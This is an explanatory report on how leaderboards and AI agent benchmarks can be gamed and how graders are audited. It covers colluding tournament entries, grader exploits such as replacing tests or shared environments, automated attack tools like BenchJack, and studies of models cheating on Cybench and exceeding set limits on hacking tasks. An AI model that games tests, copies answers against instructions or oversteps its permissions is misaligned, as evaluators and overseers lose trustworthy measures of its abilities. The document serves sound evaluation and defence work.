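Rankings based on votes can also depend on very few of them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes could change the top model. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) also tried adding and reversing votes, and found that altering less than 1 percent of them could change the top model. Both papers chose the votes for maximum effect, so these are worst cases. Losing the same number at random would rarely change the top model, but someone who wanted to rig the ranking might not need to control many votes.

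### Southampton's helpers

Some rankings depend on which opponents an entrant meets, so an owner who can supply many of those opponents has an advantage. This happened in a tournament of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players play many rounds. In each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of this game in the 1980s. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, won both.

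For a new tournament in 2004, the organisers invited researchers to enter more than one program. Of the 223 entries, 112 came from the University of Southampton. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes these entries as four teams of 28, each designed to help one leader win. The programs recognised each other by opening with a set sequence of moves. A helper that met its leader then cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected. Helpers always defected against outsiders. Moves sometimes went wrong at random, so the opening sequence used an error-correcting code that could handle one mistake.

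In a game of 200 rounds, a leader can get nearly 1,000 points from a helper, while an outsider gets about 200 at most. With 27 helpers, that gives the leader an advantage of up to 21,600 points. In the league without random errors, Southampton's programs took the top three places with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points, and the best outsider had 100,611 (Slany and Kienreich, *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). Many of the helpers ended up at the bottom (Grossman, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2004).

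The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its solution beat tit for tat, but the leader of its winning team played tit for tat against outsiders, so its advantage came from its helpers. In later simulations by Rogers and colleagues, with 18 rival strategies and one move in ten going wrong, a team of two won 48 percent of tournaments and a team of five won 96 percent.

Slany and Kienreich had tried to enter more than 10,000 helpers of their own, but the organisers accepted only one. They calculate that 100 more helpers would have given their best program 196,291 points, compared with 137,057 for Southampton's. Results in such a tournament depend mostly on how many helpers each team can enter.

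In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs, but more researchers entered teams, and Southampton again won the league with random errors. Eliminating the weakest player after each round-robin doesn't reliably stop such teams either. When random errors change some moves, helpers score well by cooperating with each other, so they tend to survive. In Rogers and colleagues' simulations, a team of five won 55 percent of these elimination tournaments.

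Another league in 2005 allowed only one program per team. Slany and Kienreich suspected two low-scoring programs of helping the winner, because both kept cooperating while it defected. But the two programs did the same for Slany and Kienreich's own entry, with which they had no arrangement, so the researchers concluded that there had probably been no collusion. An organiser who looks only at the moves could easily accuse an honest entrant.

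### Changing the pool

A strategy can win against one pool of opponents and lose against another, even without collusion. The table shows each strategy's total score after playing one 200-round game, without errors, against every member of a pool of 20.

| Pool | Tit for tat | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tit for tat, 5 always cooperate, 5 always defect | 9,995 | 9,000 | 8,040 |
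| 5 tit for tat, 10 always cooperate, 5 always defect | 9,995 | 9,000 | 12,020 |

Always defecting wins in the second pool because there are more players to exploit. In 2004, the best outsider was GRIM, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then always defects. Slany and Kienreich think it did well because half the field came from Southampton. Against helpers that always defected, GRIM lost very few points trying to cooperate.

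Tit for tat's reputation also depends partly on the pool of opponents. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) revisited Axelrod's second tournament, whose original entries survive. *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post about the work, reports that tit for tat did not win in their much larger tournament of more than 250 strategies. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

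An organiser who keeps the result of every pairing can check, without playing any more games, whether the winner depends on which entries are in the pool. The organiser can recalculate the ranking without each owner's entries in turn, then without the weakest third of the field, and then with only one entry from each near-identical set. If the winner changes, the organiser should state which pool the ranking applies to.

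### Checks for the leaderboard

- Work out how much an owner could gain from the number of entries allowed, using 0.32√(*k*/*n*) for yes/no answers. Keeping the gain below one point allows only about one entry per 1,000 hidden answers, so most competitions need a separate set of answers for the final ranking.
- Compare the precision of the reported scores with their standard error. Don't rely on rounding to stop repeated entry, and don't treat a lead smaller than the noise as a win.
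- Count all of an owner's entries together, including private ones, and look for ways they could help each other. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes one from May 2026. In some votes, a model had an advantage if the earlier answers in the conversation came from the same organisation's models, and Arena added a correction to its scoring.
- Enter the same program twice under different names and see how many places separate the copies. Then add ten more copies and check whether the best one rises or any other entrants change places.

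## Auditing the grader and the software around it

Trivial entrants can expose a grader that rewards empty or invented work. An AI agent that can edit files and run programs may also be able to interfere with the grading, so the designer has to check the grader and the harness for anything the entrant can read or change.

### How an agent benchmark produces a score

An agent benchmark gives a model a task, an environment to work in and some tools. In SWE-bench, the task is a bug report for a real piece of software, and the environment is a container, a sealed-off workspace that holds a copy of that software. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, and its output is the set of changes it made. The harness applies these changes and runs a set of tests, and the grader counts the task as solved if the tests pass.

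Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for trusting such a score:

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent solved the task.

Each condition can fail in two ways. An agent can solve the task without the ability being tested if the reference answer is somewhere in the container, and even an able agent will fail if a necessary program is missing. Tests that check too little will pass a bad repair, and tests that require a file name missing from the task instructions will fail a good one.

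### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 10 checks on tasks, 20 on graders and 13 on how developers report results. The task checks include whether the harness clears all leftovers from the previous task, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether a reference program can solve each task. Developers should also investigate odd results from pilot runs. If agents fail the easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

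What to check depends on the type of grader. A grader that searches a reply for the right answer has to account for words like "not". One that runs code on random inputs needs inputs that change the output. For example, the function ReLU returns 0 for every negative number, so a grader that tries only negative numbers will accept a program that always returns 0.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The researchers then ran experiments to measure the effect of some of the faults.

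| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | The agent could replace the tests | 100% possible with no job done |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics processors) | Random inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unvalidated model judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
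| OSWorld (using a desktop computer), browser tasks | Websites had changed since the release | 28 points too low |

The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining one published collection of AI-written programs. Some of them worked only for the shapes and layouts the grader happened to use. Another agent's programs might be more or less general, so we can't correct every KernelBench score by subtracting 31 points.

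Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 OSWorld browser tasks, or 28 percent. The OSWorld figure of 28 points looks like an upper limit, because the agent's score would be that much too low only if the agent would have passed all 13 tasks had they worked.

The checklist also helped CVE-Bench's developers, whose benchmark tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a command in a log without checking that the command had run, which made scores 32.5 points too high. In mock runs, agents succeeded suspiciously often at another type of attack, and the developers found that the agents could reach the target server directly instead of through the application. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10 points.

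### An automated attacker

Someone has to go through a checklist again for every new benchmark and every new version. Wang and colleagues, the Berkeley team whose advice on model judges came up earlier, automated the work with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** It works out how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles anything that an entrant can influence.
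2. **Flaw scan.** It compares the design with a list of eight classes of flaw, and records the location and severity of each flaw it finds.
3. **Exploit construction.** It builds an entrant that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks, runs it, and improves it.

The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on what a model could see and do in a normal run. Without these rules, BenchJack could edit the final results file, which would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

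The team derived the eight classes from past incidents and turned them into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. The last column counts the benchmarks in which each class was a main cause of the successful exploit. Four benchmarks count twice because each had two main causes.

| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
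| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code hidden in the agent's output | 2 |
| Judge prompt injection | The agent's text can give instructions to a model judge | 0 |
| Weak string matching | A loose comparison accepts wrong answers | 1 |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task | 1 |
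| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires | 0 |

BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks it audited without solving any tasks. The nine include SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld, WebArena and Terminal-Bench, a test of working at a computer's command line. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are so varied that no single exploit worked on 90 percent of them. A high score on these nine benchmarks is therefore not enough to rule out cheating, though the results don't show that the models on the leaderboards cheated.

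The audit also listed 219 separate flaws. This number is less certain than the scores, because anyone can rerun an exploit to confirm its score, while deciding what counts as a separate flaw takes judgement. It also matters less, because most of the flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one that affects the whole benchmark is enough for a perfect score.

### Why patching often fails

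Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. Almost every patch stopped the original exploit. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, only four patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. A patch that stops a known attack may do little against a new one, as with KataGo's defences.

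The team then repeated the attack and repair cycle on four better-designed benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10 percent of the tasks in each, and none in WebArena or OSWorld, though a stronger attacker might still succeed.

Making the grader too strict can also lower the exploit rate, so *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) checked that honest agents still did as well after the repairs. Its audit of 1,968 command-line tasks had found that leading models could exploit 16 percent of them. Its repair loop stopped every known and new attack on KernelBench's first level. On Terminal-Bench, it only reduced the success rate of documented exploits from 50 to 39 percent and that of attacks without hints from 39 to 17 percent.

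The loop in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) also guards against changing a grader that correctly passed good work. When the attacker gets full marks, a judge first decides whether it solved the task properly.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failed patches to the benchmarks' designs. If the agent and the grader share an environment, the agent can affect the result through the tests, the programs that run them, the files they read and the reports they write. A patch usually closes one of these routes, while moving the grader out of the agent's reach closes many at once, including some nobody has thought of.

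### Keeping the answers out of reach

Giving the grader its own environment isn't always enough, because the grader often has to run the agent's code to test it. That code can then tamper with the grading from inside the new environment. According to *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026), *BenchShield* (2026) found that this separation would close most routes to a false score on four of the seven aspects of grading it examined, but not the routes that open when the grader runs the agent's code.

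Houlamy and colleagues' own system, SplitBench, separates running the tests from judging the results. One of its tasks is to extend a small programming language so that it can take every second letter of a word, which turns "abcdef" into "ace". SplitBench grades the work as follows:

1. When the agent stops, SplitBench copies the files it changed into a fresh environment with no network access.
2. A trusted program outside that environment sends in the input, "abcdef", but keeps the expected answer.
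3. The agent's code runs and returns a value.
4. The trusted program compares the value with "ace" and decides whether the agent passes.

The trusted program checks only the value the agent's code returns, so the code can't pass by making the test software report that every test passed, as it might in an ordinary benchmark. To pass, the code has to return "ace", and that answer isn't anywhere in its environment.

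AI agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, at a median cost of about $10 each. Most of the other 22 require either a program that reaches a certain speed or something that files alone can't capture, such as a server that has to keep running. SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 98.7 percent of 1,374 comparisons, so the conversion changed very little for honest work.

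Houlamy and colleagues also report that the original graders accepted 230 of 429 attempts to tamper with the grading, while SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result was guaranteed, because they admitted a converted task only if every one of these attacks failed on it. A later campaign was a better test. An AI attacker tried to pass each task without solving it, sometimes after reading all the grading code, and passed in 64 of 307 completed attempts.

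| How the attacker passed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| A flaw in SplitBench | 0 |
| A mistake in converting the task | 2 |
| The original tests checked too little | 47 |
| Answers already public | 12 |
| Expected outputs produced without the required work | 3 |

Separation therefore seems to work well against tampering, but it can't fix a test that accepts work that doesn't solve the task. One task's original test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in a file, so a file listing millions of numbers passed. At least 34 of the 180 tasks had tests with this kind of flaw.

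The protection is also incomplete for 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks. These tasks still rely on the original test software to report whether existing features work, because converting thousands of those tests would have taken a lot of work. An agent could forge that part of the result but would still have to pass the separate tests of the new feature.

### Passes that shouldn't count

An honest agent can also benefit from weak tests, by making a mistake that they don't catch. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, looked for such mistakes in runs that had already passed. For each run, an AI auditor lists what the task's instructions require, looks for requirements that the agent may have missed, and writes new tests for them. A new test counts against the run only if:

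- the benchmark's reference solution passes it,
- the run fails it, and
- a second AI reviewer, going by the instructions alone, agrees that they require what it checks.

The first condition catches tests whose expected result is wrong. The last one keeps the grader from rejecting solutions that differ harmlessly from the reference, for example in the wording of an error message.

In one case, the task was to make a music server store the locations of album covers in its database. The official test checked only that the server could find a cover image in a folder. The agent never added the database column needed to store the location, but its version passed because it could find the image.

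TestJack rejected 1,545 of the 4,487 passing runs it checked, or 34.4 percent. The last column shows the share of all runs that passed, before and after removing the rejected ones.

| Benchmark | Passing runs checked | Rejected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
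| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

DeepSWE accounts for four-fifths of the rejected runs. Without it, the overall rejection rate falls from 34.4 to 18.6 percent, so "one in three" isn't a good estimate for coding benchmarks in general. DeepSWE's high rate is still surprising, because its developers wrote its tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from existing projects.

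Some rejections depend on how one reads the instructions. For example, a DeepSWE task about monitoring websites didn't say whether a counter should return to zero before or after the program reports a recovery. All seven passing runs reported 2, and the reference solution reported 0. If the instructions don't state a requirement and most models skip it, TestJack classifies the instructions as unclear and doesn't reject the runs. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks had unclear instructions. But most models can also make the same mistake, so the rule may miss some real errors.

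The reported savings imply that a full audit, which checks every run separately, cost about $26,000 for the 2,931 passing runs on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, or roughly $9 per run. A cheaper version audits up to three randomly chosen runs per task and reuses any successful test on all the other runs of that task. It cost $4,037 and found 72 percent of the runs that the full audit had rejected. However, only 49 percent of the runs it rejected were also rejected in the full audit. Both percentages are calculated as if the full audit were correct, so they don't measure how often it is wrong.

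Writing better tests in advance would have been even cheaper, but it would have found far fewer mistakes. Tests that TestJack wrote before looking at any runs caught 13 percent of the runs that the full audit rejected. SWE-ABS, an older tool that also works in advance, caught 10 percent.

### Auditing tasks by the thousand

A designer can also look for faulty tasks without checking each run. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI auditor that reads a task's instructions, environment files, tests and reference answer. It reports faults with evidence and a suggested repair. In a second mode, it also reads records of what agents did on the task.

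They ran the first mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged 25.7 percent of them for a major fault, such as contradictory instructions or a wrong reference answer. The rate ranged from 13 percent in mathematics to 42 percent in safety and alignment. Mathematics tasks usually have a single numerical answer, while many safety tasks need a model judge or complicated marking rules.

To check for false alarms, the researchers had human reviewers examine 56 of the major faults the auditor had reported in widely used benchmarks. The reviewers fully agreed with 73 percent of them and at least partly agreed with 91 percent. To see how much the auditor missed, the researchers compared its findings with 21 faults that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had independently decided to fix. In the second mode, the auditor had found 14 of these fully and 3 more in part. The figure of 25.7 percent is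 therefore only a rough estimate that includes some false alarms and leaves out the faults the auditor missed.

Many of these faults make a task unfairly hard. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, average scores rose by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench. TestJack's corrections lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified, which is consistent with this result because the same benchmark can pass some bad work and fail some good work.

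### Good work that fails

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all the runs on which the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that 23 of the 150 scores (15.3 percent) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the grader rejected its work, and in the other 7 the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery.

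One study checked only runs that the benchmarks had marked as failures. WebArena had wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs, while WorkArena, which tests office workflows, had no confirmed errors in 24. With so few runs, WorkArena's true error rate could still be around 10 percent. The study also couldn't measure how often these benchmarks pass bad work, since it included no passing runs.

A designer needs both error rates to correct a score. If a benchmark reports a success rate *p*, a share *a* of the passes are wrong, and a share *b* of the failures are wrong, the corrected rate is

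*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose two agents both score 60 percent, and 15 percent of each agent's failures should have been passes. If 20 percent of the first agent's passes should have been failures, its corrected score is 48 + 6 = 54 percent. If only 5 percent of the second agent's passes should have been failures, its corrected score is 57 + 6 = 63 percent. The designer should estimate the error rates separately for each agent, because applying average rates to both would leave them tied.

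### How many runs to read

Some faults are easiest to find in transcripts, the step-by-step records of what agents did. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues had AI models scan transcripts for access to the answers, broken tools, answers that are easy to guess, and unclear answer formats. The scanners found confirmed faults in several well-known benchmarks. One was CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. Some of its questions were about a graph that the agent was supposed to generate, but the code for drawing the graph already contained the answer.

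The scanners' accuracy varied widely. The most accurate caught 93 percent of the transcripts in which human reviewers saw an easily guessed answer, and correctly cleared 86 percent of the rest. The least accurate caught 17 percent of the transcripts with broken tools. These figures may be too favourable, because the reviewers could see the scanners' results before making their own judgments. Scanners can't find a fault in the grader that leaves no trace in the transcript, so they don't replace an attack on the grader itself.

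Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts a designer must read to conclude that a fault is rare. Suppose a fault appears in 5 percent of transcripts, and a human reader notices it 80 percent of the time. The chance of spotting it in any one transcript is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percent, and the chance of reading 75 transcripts without spotting it is 0.96^75, or just under 5 percent. A designer who reads 75 transcripts without finding the fault can therefore be about 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than 5 percent of them. A scanner that detects only half of the cases needs about 120 transcripts for the same confidence. The calculation treats the transcripts as independent, so they should come from many different tasks, because 75 runs of the same three tasks would provide little evidence about the rest of the benchmark.

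## Deciding whether a shortcut counts against the test

A simple strategy can get a high score without the test being broken. The task may be easy, or the strategy may take more skill than it appears to. Four questions help a designer to tell which it is:

1. Did the strategy use only information and actions that the rules permit?
2. Does it still work on a changed version of the task?
3. Would the people who rely on the score accept the result?
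4. Does it alter the ranking of real entrants?

The organiser can disqualify an entrant that broke a rule, but the test still needs repair because a forbidden action earned points. A score can also be meaningless when the entrant broke no rule. Shao and colleagues describe an agent whose task in the benchmark WildClawBench was to summarise a book chapter. The agent read the chapter and stopped without writing anything, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks.

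A designer can often expose a shortcut by changing details that shouldn't matter. In one task, an entrant gets data on several variables and has to work out which ones cause which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. Shao and colleagues report that assuming this order raised one method's score from 0.018 to 0.639. Shuffling the variables would remove that advantage without hurting a method that works out the causes from the data.

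Another check is to remove what the task is meant to test and see whether the strategy still works. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o had completed one CVE-Bench task without using the software flaw it was supposed to exploit. It kept sending the server random data until the server stopped responding. That would probably work on a server without the flaw too, so this success is not evidence that GPT-4o can exploit the flaw.

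Whether the result is acceptable depends on what its user wants to know. A company should count GPT-4o's attack as a success if it wants to know whether an AI agent could knock its server offline, but not if it wants to know whether agents can exploit newly discovered flaws.

The shortcut's effect on the ranking shows how much damage it has done so far. If it adds five points to every model's score, the leaderboard can still be used to choose between models, but not to tell whether any of them is good enough. If only some models use the shortcut, the order may also be wrong.

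| Explanation | What the designer would find |
|---|---|
| The test is broken | The strategy fails after a harmless change, or still works without the thing the task is about |
| The task is easy | The strategy survives harmless changes, users accept it, and a beginner or a short script can carry it out |
| The strategy is skilful | The strategy survives harmless changes, users accept it, and few entrants can find it or carry it out |

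Some shortcuts are hard to classify. In CoreWars, small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. A Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to write such a program. The grader plays it against each opponent for 100 rounds, and the program can remember earlier rounds. One agent's program tried two ready-made strategies, noted which won more often, and used that one for the remaining rounds. Shao and colleagues count this as exploiting the format, and expect the program to do badly against other opponents. But good players also adapt to their opponents. Playing the program against new opponents would show which description fits better.

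### Sirlin's case for playing to win

David Sirlin, a game designer and tournament player, argues that players should use any tactic the game allows. In *Introducing...the Scrub*, he describes the "scrub", a player who loses because he follows rules that aren't in the game. In the fighting game Street Fighter, for example, a scrub won't throw an opponent five times in a row because it seems cheap. Sirlin thinks that anyone who keeps losing to a repeated throw should learn to counter it, and that if the throw is too hard to counter, a player who wants to win would be foolish not to use it.

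Sirlin also thinks that complaints about skill are often really about style. One opponent who performed many difficult moves lost to Sirlin's simple ones and complained that they took no skill. Sirlin advised him to try to win rather than show off difficult moves. A benchmark designer can make the same mistake by rejecting a short solution just because they expected a long one.

Sirlin bases his argument partly on experience. He says most tactics that look unbeatable have a counter, but players find it only if others use the tactic seriously. In Street Fighter Alpha 2, for example, a bug let a very damaging attack hit a standing opponent who should have been able to block it. This made standing up dangerous, but players learned to interrupt the attack, and Sirlin thinks the game was still excellent.

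Sirlin accepts a few bans. According to *What Should Be Banned?*, a ban must be enforceable, precisely defined and warranted. A shooting game's ban on staying in one place for three minutes fails on precision, because staying for 2 minutes and 59 seconds may become the best tactic. Sirlin tells players to show that a ban is warranted by winning some tournaments with the tactic. One clear case of a warranted ban was Akuma, a secret character in Super Street Fighter II Turbo whom most other characters could not beat. American players banned him almost without debate.

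A harder case from the same game is Old Sagat, who may not be the best of the permitted characters. Top players in Japan informally avoid him because he easily beats half the others, and many think the game has more variety without him. After ten years of tournaments, Sirlin considers avoiding him only just reasonable. The argument for doing so depends on what the players want from the game as well as on what its rules allow.

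Sirlin mostly blames designers for bad rules. He urges them to fix bugs after release if they can, and in *Playing to Win Overview* he attributes games that fail under expert play to sloppy design.

### A score as a claim about an ability

The opposing view starts from the different purposes of tournaments and tests. People hold a tournament to find out who wins under its rules, so a legal win needs no further justification. People mostly use a benchmark score to predict how a model will do on other work. If the model got its score without using the ability that work needs, the prediction has no basis, even if the model broke no rule.

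Shao and colleagues measure the damage by what they call the Mislead gap,

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended),

which is the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. They found five cases with a fair comparison, and the gaps ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are individual cases of serious flaws, so they aren't an estimate of how much the average benchmark score is inflated.

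It is often hard to tell whether an entrant worked out an answer or copied it, because the two answers can be identical. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, trace where the values in a correct answer came from. A value the agent typed in without calculating it or reading it anywhere counts against the run only if the task required a calculation. This rule is sensible because stating a well-known fact doesn't require one.

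Only 19 of 84 passing runs on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, also passed this check and three others. Not all of the other 65 used shortcuts, because one check also rejects results that change when the agent repeats the task.

Both views make the designer responsible for fixing the rules, but they differ on what to do with the score in the meantime. Sirlin would let the win stand. Someone who treats the score as evidence would withdraw the claim about ability, and can do so without accusing the entrant of anything.

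### The sorting-network task

AutoLab is a set of 36 research and engineering tasks for AI agents. In one of them, the agent must design a network that sorts 16 numbers using as few comparators as possible. A comparator looks at two positions and swaps their numbers if they are in the wrong order, and a sorting network is a fixed list of comparators that sorts every input. A program can fully check a network by running it on all 2^16 = 65,536 sequences of zeros and ones, because a network that sorts all of these will sort any 16 numbers.

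Shao and colleagues say the task is meant to measure search, but its metadata mentions a known 60-comparator network that is also published elsewhere. The agent submitted that network and got full marks, and the record of the run contains no sign of a search.

By Sirlin's reasoning, the agent did well. The network works, it matches the best published result, and Shao and colleagues mention no rule against using a known solution. A ban on known solutions would fail Sirlin's criteria, so the designer would have to change the task instead. The ban would be hard to enforce, because a model may remember the network from its training and never look it up. It would also be hard to define, because turning the network upside down gives another one that looks different and works just as well.

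If the score is meant to measure how well the agent searches, it doesn't, because the agent used a published answer instead of searching. The agent may still be good at searching. Shao and colleagues give no Mislead gap for this task, so it is unclear what the agent would have scored without that answer. Changing the task could provide evidence, for example by forbidding comparators between certain pairs of positions so that the published network no longer qualifies.

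An engineer who needs to sort 16 numbers would be happy with the published network and annoyed if the agent spent hours looking for it. But someone testing whether AI agents can discover new algorithms should ignore the result. The task could also rank agents wrongly, because an agent that searched well and found a network with 61 comparators would score below one that copied the published network.

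For a benchmark, the second view is the better guide to what the score means. The full marks are good evidence that the agent can supply a known answer, but not that it can find a new one. Sirlin's criteria still help in deciding how to respond to the shortcut, because they show why a new task would work better than a new prohibition.

### If no real model uses the shortcut

One objection is that a shortcut, such as those BenchJack found, is harmless until an ordinary entrant uses it.

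For scores that already exist, this objection is right. Shao and colleagues found shortcuts in 24 of AutoLab's 36 tasks:

| Kind of shortcut | Tasks |
|---|---|
| A flaw in the timing or grading | 11 |
| Hidden information that the agent could read | 8 |
| A publicly known answer | 4 |
| Predictable test data | 1 |

In several of these tasks, the agent did the work without using the shortcut. One task was to write a fast program for matching the records in two tables. The agent could have read the expected number of matches and a checksum from a file, but it wrote a genuine program. Another task timed the sorting of 50 million numbers and used the same numbers in all five trials, so a program could have stored the answer after the first trial. The agent wrote a genuine sorting program instead. The study's abstract reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7 percent of AutoLab tasks, but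 that figure counts every task with a shortcut, whether or not the agent used it.

Shao and colleagues answer that a benchmark can't depend on its current entrants not using a shortcut, because a later model may be better at finding it or more likely to use it. An organiser who leaves the shortcut open therefore has to check every new entrant's runs, which could easily take more work than moving an answer file out of reach once.

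Models did use the shortcut on Frontier Science, another benchmark the researchers audited, which is meant to test whether an agent can work through a research problem. The researchers' AI judge found the score misleading in 331 of 494 passing runs (67 percent), mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied from it. The two models tested had similar rates, 65 percent for GPT-5.5 and 70 percent for Kimi K2.6. The researchers also checked the judge against 53 runs they had labelled by hand. It caught 29 of the 38 that copied and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine derivations, so the true rate may be higher than 67 percent.

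### How often models take shortcuts

Several groups have found that models take shortcuts without anyone suggesting it. In 2025, the independent evaluator METR found that leading models did so in 0.7 percent of runs on its general tasks and over 30 percent of runs on its research engineering tasks, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that every model it tested on hacking tasks with set limits sometimes tried to go beyond those limits, and that more capable models didn't do so consistently more or less often.

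Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag. Because the puzzles come from past competitions, many of their solutions are online, and the agents could search the web. The researchers either said nothing about cheating, told the agents to solve the puzzle legitimately, or warned them that cheating meant automatic failure. An AI judge, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers then checked each run for signs of cheating.

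| Instruction | Runs that passed | Passes with signs of cheating | Clean passes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 of 506 (41.5%) | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Solve it legitimately | 204 of 483 (42.2%) | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| Cheating means failure | 185 of 506 (36.6%) | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

Nearly all the cheating in the first row consisted of searching the web for solutions, which no instruction had forbidden. Sirlin would presumably call that legitimate play. The cheating in the other two rows is harder to defend, because the agents had explicit instructions against it.

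Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 41.5 and 26.1 percent to cheating. This assumes a model that looked up a solution couldn't have solved the puzzle itself. The other rows suggest that it often could have, because clean passes were much more common when the models were told not to cheat. If the models could score 34.4 percent without cheating, then cheating added about 7 points to the average score, not 15.

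The same problem affects the ranking. With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but only 8 of Opus's passes were clean, compared with 15 of GPT-5.5's. With the plain instruction, Opus passed 20 and GPT-5.5 passed 17, all cleanly. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance, so Opus's three-task lead doesn't show that it is better. But Opus can clearly solve far more than eight of these tasks, so counting only its clean passes from the first run would badly underrate it.

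The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It tracks how often 20 models cheat as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs.

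### What these rates say about one benchmark

These studies show that a designer can't assume models will ignore a shortcut. They don't show how much any other benchmark's scores are inflated. If an entrant uses a shortcut in a share *u* of its runs, and the average Mislead gap in those runs is *G*, the shortcut raises its score by

*u* × *G*.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 40 percent of its runs and always passes when it does. If it would have passed 90 percent of those runs without the shortcut, its score is 4 points too high. If it would have passed only 10 percent of them, its score is 36 points too high, even though it took the shortcut just as often.

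The rate also depends on the test. METR's two figures differ by a factor of more than 40. In 2025, CAISI's review of Cybench runs found only four cases of a model solving a puzzle by finding its solution online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Kouremetis and colleagues tested newer models, gave them dedicated search tools and counted any pass with signs of cheating, so their much higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that models have become less honest.

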